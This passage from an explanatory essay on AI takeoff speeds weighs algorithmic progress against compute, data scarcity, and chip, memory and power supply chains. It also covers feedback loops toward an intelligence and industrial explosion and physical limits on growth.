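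Most of the difference disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues took scale into account. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. If that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, switching to an early kind of transformer would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 352. After 2022, developers adopted a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. It contributes a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. The combined factor is 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings.

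This is a long extrapolation, since none of the networks had more than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest models of 2023 were thousands of times bigger. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, and the experiments leave out changes in training data and everything invented after 2023. The two changes would still account for most of the explained gain if the measured difference in trend were wrong by a quarter, so that general result is more reliable than the figure of 352.

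If training runs had stayed very small, the decade's new algorithms might have made them only 20 times more efficient. An acceleration on fixed chips would begin with very large runs, but new algorithms would still bring smaller gains than if computing power kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until more chips arrive. Nobody knows how many methods exist that would keep improving capability on fixed hardware.

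Forethought is generally confident about a software explosion, but its *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes this problem seriously. It considers a case in which algorithms would improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the return to research, which could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues used for that return, 1.2 to 1.9, would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below the threshold of 1.

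Growing computing power may also be necessary for finding good methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. A comment on the paper's LessWrong copy disputes this, noting that researchers first found three of the largest advances, including the transformer, in experiments equivalent to about an hour on one modern chip. That is some ten million times smaller than a leading training run at the time of the comment. The three cases show that a method worth more at large scale can still look promising in a small test, but they leave out any methods that researchers abandoned because they looked useless in small tests.

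### If a laboratory lost its chips

More calculation with the existing data is unlikely to settle the value of the elasticity. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

A natural experiment would need a laboratory that kept its staff but suddenly lost much of its computing power for reasons unrelated to its research, such as a cancelled cloud contract, an export ban or a fire in a data centre. Economists could then compare how quickly its algorithms improved before and after the loss, and how quickly they improved at similar laboratories that lost nothing. The loss would have to be drastic. If the laboratory lost half its chips, its research effort would fall to 67% of the earlier level at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 73% at an elasticity of 2, a difference too small to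 detect with present measures. If it lost 90%, effort would fall to 18% at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 43% at an elasticity of 2.

Laboratories that have always had few chips are poor evidence of how far extra thinking could replace experiments, because they can copy what richer rivals discover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Copying evidently doesn't remove their need for experiments, but this doesn't show how much extra thinking could reduce it.

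A company could also run the test on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers would have to distinguish small differences, since doubling the researchers raises effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. Their suggestion of using AI researchers in place of people looks more promising. A company might be able to afford to give one team 100 times as much AI labour with no more chips for experiments, and the predicted gain in effort in the table above then ranges from twofold to thirtyfold.

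### Better data or better algorithms

The data AI models learn from may also be scarce. Forecasts of a software explosion usually assume that past algorithmic progress will continue, but "algorithmic progress" often means any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of this improvement came from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers this possible.

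Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and text collections of 2019 with later ones. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens, or word fragments, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open collections covered far more of the web, and their makers trained programs to predict which pages would improve a model. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading, the improvements in data mattered much more than the changes in model design.

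An intelligence explosion would not necessarily need more data, because researchers can use the same text in every experiment. But they would need better data, and developers have mostly improved data by keeping good human work and throwing out bad. This method cannot produce examples better than the best human work, which an AI would need to surpass the best researchers.

Automatically checked tasks can provide some of the training data. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so an AI can attempt thousands of problems and keep the solutions that pass. Games work the same way, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. An AI can also think about a question for a long time and then train its successor to give the improved answer at once. These methods produce higher-quality data than humans do,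 but they use computing power that could have gone to experiments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports some guesses that data generation already uses around 20% of developers' computing power.

Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when human examples run out, after which progress would accelerate as before. Suppose successive steps to better AI would have taken 12 months, six months, three months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If making good data lengthens every step by half, the total rises to 36 months, but each step still takes half as long as the one before. The argument depends on the extra difficulty being about the same at every step. If good data became twice as hard to make each time, every step would take as long as the last and progress would stop accelerating.

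AI would also have little training data about new inventions. Current AI understands the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. A technique that an AI invented last week has none, and a few AI-written papers would not be enough, because AI needs many more examples than a person does. AI could write its own tutorials, but models trained purely on synthetic text often do worse than models whose training includes some human writing. Forethought would be surprised if all these data problems together more than doubled the length of an explosion. It is less confident about the stage before the explosion, because data on skills such as choosing a good research question are already scarce, and this shortage could delay the automation of AI research.

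Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, expects longer delays. He told Transformer that much of what AI researchers know, such as how to run an enormous computing cluster, exists only in their heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, has faced a similar problem and said that trying to do the work too quickly will "just produce slop." Tasks that teach a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, need expert attackers to design them, and there are few to hire.

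In most of the domains where a superintelligence must outdo people, work can't be checked automatically. Davidson thinks an AI that was superb at research would invent a way of learning from as few examples as people need. Such learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. A method that works in one field also usually works in others, as the transformer did for text, images and sound. The examples the AI still needed could then be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI would have more than 300 years of experience of every job. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, if companies agree to share their data. The sceptics doubt that a learning method developed on computer tasks would transfer so easily. They point to self-driving cars, which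 have taken decades because they have to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

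## How fast chip production and electricity supply can grow

An AI company that wants more computing power needs processors, memory, a building to house them and electricity to run them. It can get chips from existing factories within months, but in late 2026 those factories are running at full capacity, so another customer gets fewer. The world's total chip supply grows faster only if somebody builds more factories, which takes years.

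Chip production starts with lithography machines, which print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. Chip factories, called fabs, use these and hundreds of other machines to make processors and memory. A packaging plant then joins the processors and memory, and the packaged chips go into servers in a data centre, which draws power from the grid or its own generators.

Much of this can happen at the same time, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of the separate waits. Suppose a new fab takes four years, a data centre two and a half, and a gas turbine to power it five. The chips will then sit idle for a year until the turbine arrives. Getting the turbine two years earlier would bring the computing power forward by only one year, because the fab would then finish last, and building the data centre faster would not bring it forward at all.

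Chip production can grow quickly even though each fab takes years to build, as long as companies start more fabs every year. But it can't speed up quickly in response to a surprise. If AI suddenly became far more useful in 2028, the supply of chips in 2029 would still depend largely on decisions companies made before that happened.

### Lithography machines

Fabs print the finest details of advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) said its capacity for the year was about 65 standard EUV machines. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028.

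Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, up from the 44 that ASML shipped in 2025. Yearly output would grow 2.5-fold in three years. By October, ASML no longer thought this would be enough to meet demand in 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to raise 2028 output further. It was already receiving orders for 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

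ASML's current lithography machine processes 230 wafers an hour and, judging by the company's third-quarter sales, costs about €240 million. Each wafer goes through several times because a chip has many layers. If a wafer needs 20 exposures and the machine runs 70% of the time, one machine can process about 70,000 wafers a year. A new model, due in early 2027, processes 260 an hour, which would raise that to about 80,000.

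ASML also sells upgrades that make installed machines faster. Tom's Hardware reports that these can add capacity considerably sooner than new machines or fabs, and strong demand for them helped push ASML's service and upgrade sales €400 million above its forecast for the quarter. Upgrades are one of the few quick ways to make more chips, but the gains are modest. Going from 230 wafers to 260 is a 13% improvement, and it increases a fab's output only if the other machines can keep up.

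### Building a fab and getting it to work

TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker and makes processors for Nvidia, Apple and most other designers of advanced chips. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said several times that there were "no shortcuts" to adding capacity. He told analysts that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full volume. That makes three to five years in all.

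A new manufacturing process takes even longer. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and reach high volume. TSMC expects to start volume production with its next major process, A14, in 2028. At the same speed, A14 chips should use 25% to 30% less power than chips made with the 2-nanometre process, the newest now in use. The 2-nanometre process reached volume production at the end of 2025 and brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

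TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) puts the start of high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC first has to move in the equipment and get it working.

Some projects are faster. TSMC has decided to build another fab in Tainan for its older 3-nanometre process and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the company's October results. That is at most 20 months after the announcement, well below Wei's own range. Some preparation may have come earlier, and TSMC has made 3-nanometre chips since late 2022 and already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan. A company can evidently copy a familiar factory where it already has staff and suppliers much faster than it can build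 a new kind of factory somewhere else.

Elon Musk hopes to build a chip factory quickly without those advantages. His Terafab project, which analysts in April 2026 described as newly announced, aims to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028. That would be roughly two and a half years from announcement to volume production, and Musk admits that the schedule is very uncertain. TSMC has held early talks about working with Terafab, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any joint fab, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own. Until the project makes chips in volume, it isn't evidence that a newcomer can build a fab faster than usual.

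TSMC is also converting equipment in its existing fabs from the 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one. It normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3-nanometre chips. Conversion is faster than building new fabs, but it reduces 5-nanometre capacity.

### Why chipmakers don't build even more

TSMC invested $101 billion over the three years to 2025. It planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 alone, then raised this to $60 billion to $64 billion in July. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept that budget in October and expects to invest more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under way, 13 of them in Taiwan. It has also raised its planned investment in Arizona by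 $100 billion to $265 billion, but has not said when it will spend the money.

TSMC could probably spend more, but an idle fab is an expensive mistake. Wei told analysts in July that he believes each customer's forecast of its own needs, but that the forecasts can't all come true. If five companies each expect to win half of the market, their orders add up to two and a half times what the market can absorb. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and builds to meet it.

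The growth of chip production depends partly on what investors and managers expect, as well as on how fast fabs can be built. If they were convinced that AI was about to transform the economy, they would build far more fabs than TSMC is building now, though the extra fabs would still take years to open.

Geography can also slow chip production. TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth parts in case China restricts exports, according to a Reuters report cited by Observer. In April 2026, amid trouble in the Middle East, the company expected to pay more for certain chemicals and gases, and Taiwan's government had secured enough natural gas for power stations until at least May. TSMC foresaw no interruption, but Taiwan makes nearly all the world's most advanced processors and imports its fuel.

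### Packaging

An AI processor needs packaging that connects it to memory closely enough for data to flow at the required speed. Most AI chips rely on TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Wei said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), published in the trade newspaper Digitimes, described shortages of CoWoS and of TSMC's two most advanced processes in the September quarter, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity.

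TSMC has added a lot of packaging capacity every year, but in October its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it still fell short of demand. The company doesn't publish its output of CoWoS, its advanced chip packaging, but it says that packaging, testing, mask making and a few other items will take 10% to 20% of its 2026 investment, or between $6 billion and $13 billion.

Packaging may be easier to expand than wafer production because it needs less advanced machinery and TSMC has competitors in packaging. Intel offers a rival method called EMIB, and Wei said he welcomed such alternatives because customers who have their chips packaged elsewhere can buy more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC is also building a pilot line for packaging chips on large panels, but it expects production to begin a couple of years later.

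### The memory shortage

Memory makers are under even more pressure. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) says the South Korean company SK Hynix has about 57% of the HBM market, with Samsung and the American company Micron as its main rivals. In March, Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said the industry's supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand and that adding more takes at least four to five years.

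SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, agrees. In August, he said he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. Both men run companies that profit when buyers expect a shortage, because worried buyers sign long contracts at high prices. But buyers are committing their own money based on the forecast. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

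New plants will bring some relief before 2030. SK Hynix expected to spend about 20 months building a $13 billion plant in South Korea to package and test HBM, and to finish it at the end of 2027. Samsung's next memory fab should open by 2028, and Micron expects the first output from a $9.6 billion HBM plant in Japan no earlier than 2028.

SK Hynix has the money to expand faster. It made an operating profit of 83 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the minimum of 40 trillion won it plans to invest in capacity in the whole year. It also intends to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on another investment. Either it can't build much faster, or it fears that demand will fall before new plants pay for themselves. Its investors do fear that, judging by its shares, which had lost just over half their value since the middle of the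 year.

AI companies have suffered less from the shortage than other buyers, because memory makers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM. People who buy phones and computers pay much of the cost. The research firm Gartner forecast in February that the combined prices of memory and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of 2026, and that computer shipments would fall by about 10%. Diverting production gets AI companies more memory quickly, but it can't go on for long, because the industry has only so much ordinary production left to divert.

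### Data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. It projects roughly 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, or about 14% growth a year. These figures include data centres that do no AI work, so AI's electricity use can grow faster than the total. The 2030 figure is a forecast of use rather than an upper limit on what could be built.

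The largest AI site in September 2026 was Colossus 2, which Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 946 megawatts. Running at that level all year, it would use 8.3 terawatt-hours, or 1.7% of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

A data centre usually takes two to three years to build, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). xAI has been much faster. It bought a building for Colossus 2 in March 2025, about a year and a half before Epoch AI ranked the site first. xAI says its earlier Memphis site, the original Colossus, took 122 days to reach 100,000 chips and another 92 days to double that.

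xAI saved time by using existing buildings and by bringing in gas turbines on trailers before the grid could supply enough power. Local residents and civil-rights groups objected to the pollution and said the company lacked permits for the turbines. Other developers could copy the method, but only where they can find gas, turbines and officials willing to allow it.

### Waiting for electricity

Most large sites need a grid connection, and waiting for one can take longer than building the site. In 2024, Dominion Energy, the utility for the world's densest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, warned that large new data centres might wait up to seven years to be connected. The wait is long partly because heavy users often need new transmission lines, which the IEA says take four to eight years in advanced economies. Political decisions can also lengthen the wait, as when Texas ordered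 a pause in August 2026.

New power stations also have to wait to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American plant that began operating in 2023 had applied for its connection almost five years earlier. For plants completed in 2008, the typical wait was less than two years. Many applicants withdraw, and because each application affects the studies for the others, speculative applications delay serious ones.

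Equipment is scarce too. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and users, took about two and a half years to arrive after being ordered in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The firm expected the American supply of these transformers to fall about 30% short of demand that year.

Developers can avoid much of the grid problem by generating power on site, but large gas turbines come mainly from three companies: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. GE Vernova expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, and planned to raise production to 20 gigawatts a year by the middle of 2026. At that rate, the queue would take about four years to clear. Smaller turbines and engines arrive sooner but usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

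Using the existing grid better may be a cheaper solution. Power companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimates that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by an average of 0.25%, mostly in those peak hours. That is more than the average power use of all the world's data centres in 2025.

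The estimate leaves out local limits on transmission lines, so a particular site might still have to wait. But an AI company could pause a training run for a few hours far more easily than a hospital could cut its power use. If regulators and utilities agreed to connect data centres on those terms, many could connect before anyone built new power stations for them. Part of the delay in power supply therefore comes from rules that people could change fairly quickly, which is less true of the delay in building fabs.

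### Which shortage matters most

The table brings the waits together. The power figures date from 2024 and 2025, and conditions vary a great deal between places.

| What is needed | Main suppliers | Output or demand | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | about 65 in 2026, perhaps 110 in 2028 | orders in late 2026 were for delivery in 2028 |
| Advanced fabs | TSMC | nearly 20 plants under way, including packaging | 3 to 5 years, under 2 in the quickest case |
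| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | memory wafers over 20% short of demand | 4 to 5 years for more wafers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | not published | about 20 months to build SK Hynix's HBM plant |
| Data centres | many builders | 485 terawatt-hours used in 2025 | 2 to 3 years, about 18 months for Colossus 2 |
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and others | American supply about 30% short in 2025 | about 2.5 years |
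| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | about 20 gigawatts a year from GE Vernova | 4 years or more |
| Grid connections | local utilities | varies by region | up to 7 years in northern Virginia |

People in the industry disagree about which of these shortages holds AI back most. In April, an analyst at JP Morgan told Wei that all his customers were calling wafers the biggest constraint. Three months later Wei blamed packaging, and SK Hynix points to memory. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that he was short of powered buildings to plug chips into, rather than short of chips. Ganglani reports that in October 2026 investors were still worried about bottlenecks in data-centre construction.

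TSMC has tried to check the last point by sending teams to the United States to look at the cloud companies' building sites and power supplies. NOWnews reports that Wei found the companies well prepared. His assessment carries some weight because TSMC would lose money if it built fabs for customers who had nowhere to put the chips. But Wei was also reassuring investors, and he didn't publish what the teams had seen.

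These accounts can all be partly right, because a finished system needs every part. Suppose that in some year the industry could make processors for 100 data centres, package enough for 90, supply memory for 85 and find power for 95. It could complete only 85. If memory makers raised their output by 10%, they could supply about 93, but the industry could complete only 90 because packaging would now be the limit. Shortages can also differ between companies, so one in Virginia may be short of power while another in Memphis is short of chips.

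Profits offer some objective evidence of scarcity, since suppliers can charge more for scarce products. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix kept about 80% of its revenue as operating profit, TSMC 59% and ASML 44%, which suggests that memory is the scarcest of their products. However, TSMC's and ASML's profits understate how scarce their products are. TSMC deliberately holds its prices down, and Wei said in July that raising them four- or fivefold would drive his customers out of business. ASML's recently negotiated price increases will have their full effect only from 2028.

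In late 2026, the supply of finished chips probably limits the world's AI computing more than power does, and memory and packaging are both in very short supply. Customers have committed to more than half of SK Hynix's output two years ahead, which they probably wouldn't have done if they expected to lack the electricity to use it. In the longer run ASML may become the limit, because every new advanced fab needs its machines. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but three months later ASML admitted that it can't fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028.

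### A thousandfold gain in seven and a half years

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. About half of this growth came from using more chips and half from better ones, each contributing a factor of about 1.6 a year. The systems' power use doubled every year. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold gain takes

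ln(1,000) ÷ ln(2.5) = 7.5 years.

The industries behind those systems are growing more slowly:

| What is growing | Yearly growth | Time for a tenfold gain | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Their power use | 2-fold | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| TSMC's revenue from AI chips, its January 2026 forecast | about 57% | 5.1 years | 15 years |
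| ASML's planned output of EUV machines, 2026–2028 | 30% | 8.8 years | 26 years |
| World data-centre electricity use, IEA projection | 14% | 17 years | 51 years |

The rows measure different things, and nobody expects data centres to use a thousand times as much electricity. But the rows do show that the leading systems have grown much faster than the supply chain behind them. This was possible because chips have become more powerful without using proportionally more silicon or electricity, AI has taken a growing share of the world's chips, and companies have gathered more chips in one place.

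Chips can keep improving for some time, but AI's share of advanced chip production can't rise above 100%. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 61% in the first. Raising that share to 100% would increase high-performance computing revenue by only about half. After that, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as advanced chip production as a whole. If the number of chips grew by 30% a year, in line with ASML's plans, and each year's chips were 1.6 times as good as the previous year's, computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year and a thousandfold gain would take nine and a half years.

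Electricity could slow the largest sites sooner. If power use kept doubling every year, a successor to Colossus 2 would need about 176 gigawatts by the time performance had risen a thousandfold. That is more than three times the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. Pilz and colleagues noted that continuing the trend only to 2030 would produce a system with two million chips that cost $200 billion and needed 9 gigawatts. They thought the industry might be able to provide the chips and the money, but doubted that it could supply so much power in one place. Companies can ease the problem by spreading a training run over several sites, but they then have to send huge amounts of data between them.

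The waiting times matter most if AI progress speeds up suddenly. Suppose AI takes over AI research at the start of 2028, and companies immediately order ten times as many chips. By Wei's usual times, fabs begun that month would reach full volume between 2031 and 2033. Until then, they would have to rely on plants already under way, on upgrades and on chips taken from other uses. An AI company that was using half of its chips to serve customers could immediately double its research computing, but only once, by turning those customers away.

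These limits apply to hardware. Better software needs no new fab, memory plant or power line, though research on it may still depend on experiments. Algorithmic efficiency has recently tripled each year. If AI made that progress ten times faster on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about seven and a half months. Computing hardware growing at its recent pace would less than double in that time.

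## Whether AI could speed up the building of chip factories and power plants

A chip factory takes three to five years to reach full production when people design it, build it and equip it. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI could take over this work, starting with the engineering and later controlling robots to do the building. The chips from the new factories would then run more AI.

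### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories, along with the mines and machine shops that supply them.

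| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to refit fabs and make a stock of new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new fabs | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The percentages are rough judgements about fully automated loops, and they leave out regulation and war.

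Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because that work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip research would come next, because it is more varied, its experiments are physical, and much of its knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI. Robots that can build a chip factory would come last. This order gives three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only AI that improves AI software, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs more factories as well. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for an AI-technology explosion and 90% for a full-stack one.

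The slower loops are rated more likely to accelerate because their returns look higher. Progress accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, each doubling of research has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Thorstad's semiconductor figures imply the same return, with 21 doublings under Moore's law for just over four doublings of research effort. However, that effort included laboratories and test equipment, and AI would mainly add thinking, so the return to AI's contribution alone would be lower.

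In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as they have enough materials. Any improvement in the robots would then make growth accelerate. So even if software progress on existing chips slowed down again, as it would if experiments were the bottleneck, an explosion could still follow once AI could make better chips and more of them.

### How far the limits are

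The size of an explosion also depends on how much effective compute can still grow. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that software, chips and energy together could raise it by about 24 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought's later essay gives 23 because its estimate for software is one order of magnitude lower.

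The software figure starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. If the first AI as good as a top human expert takes 10²⁹ operations to train, it learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching the brain would be a gain of five orders of magnitude. Learning could be more efficient still, since people spend little of their lives studying and evolution searches blindly. Davidson guesses that this adds another four to 12 orders. The midpoint of the total is 13, most of which comes from his guess about how far learning could improve beyond the human brain.

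Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At ten erasures per operation, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips do about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve three-million-fold, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The present kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold.

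Davidson and colleagues put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and suppose that it could grow 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. They also suppose that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two factors gives their energy figure of 300,000-fold growth, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add nine more.

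The starting figure for AI's share of the world's electricity is now probably too low, but correcting it would still leave room for growth of about five orders of magnitude. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6% of a world total of roughly 30,000. If AI accounts for 10% to 20% of that, as Davidson and colleagues assumed, it uses 0.16% to 0.33% of the world's electricity. If it accounts for 40%, it uses about 0.65%, and the room for growth is about 100,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold.

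The 3,000-fold increase in energy is more doubtful. Humanity uses energy of all kinds at an average rate of about 20 terawatts. A 3,000-fold increase would bring that to 60,000 terawatts, about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and few people would want to live on a planet that used that much. Capturing 1% of the sunlight would raise the energy supply about 100-fold and leave AI room to grow 10,000-fold.

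Even that lower limit is a long way off. Forethought equates about three orders of magnitude with one advance the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so there may be room for several such advances before reaching physical limits. These limits are too distant to slow a takeoff in its early years, when any slowing would come from the time it takes to build things.

### Robots that build robots

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how physical production might speed up in the same way as research. They expect this to start after an intelligence explosion and move more slowly, because a company can copy a trained AI a million times at once but has to build a million robots one by one.

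In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do and advise each of them, and AI might also plan the work of whole factories. The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. The number of manual workers could also double if office workers who lost their jobs moved into manual work. From such figures, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a tenfold rise in physical output. In the summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they expect this rise within a few years.

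This estimate is probably too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they have better workers and machines, so multiplying the gains together counts some of them twice. Making ten times as many goods would also take far more steel and electricity, which advice doesn't produce.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly such an industry could double:

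- **Factories.** American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The essay prints billions by mistake.) If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
- **Robots.** A $100,000 humanoid that works day and night, twice as well as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, does $240,000 of work a year. It pays for itself in five months. But a growing population of robots also needs new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back to about one.

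Both calculations depend on prices in an economy where people do most of the work. The factory estimate also treats food and medicine as if they could become machine tools. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each at times doubled about every two years.

Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Based on experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling, the number of robots grows a thousandfold in about five and a half years, instead of the ten it would take at a constant growth rate.

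The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Complex things can therefore copy themselves quickly, but the comparison is limited because animals don't have to make computer chips to reproduce.

### The slow start of an automated economy

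Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses official US tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after accounting for construction delays. If half the output went to consumption, it would double every 20 months.

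Such an economy could grow faster than ours because it could make its own workers. Building twice as many factories today would achieve little because there would be nobody to staff them. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on new inventions, so the argument that ideas get harder to find doesn't apply to it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives his estimate that output could double every four to eight months if production methods changed to suit robots. Switching from fossil fuels to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years.

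But the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start growing at that rate. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the changeover, using the output of electricity and other utilities as its main measure because they are the slowest of the essential industries to expand:

| Conditions after full automation | Output doubles | Output reaches four times today's level |
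|---|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Factories run day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Day and night, with half-year construction delays and half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

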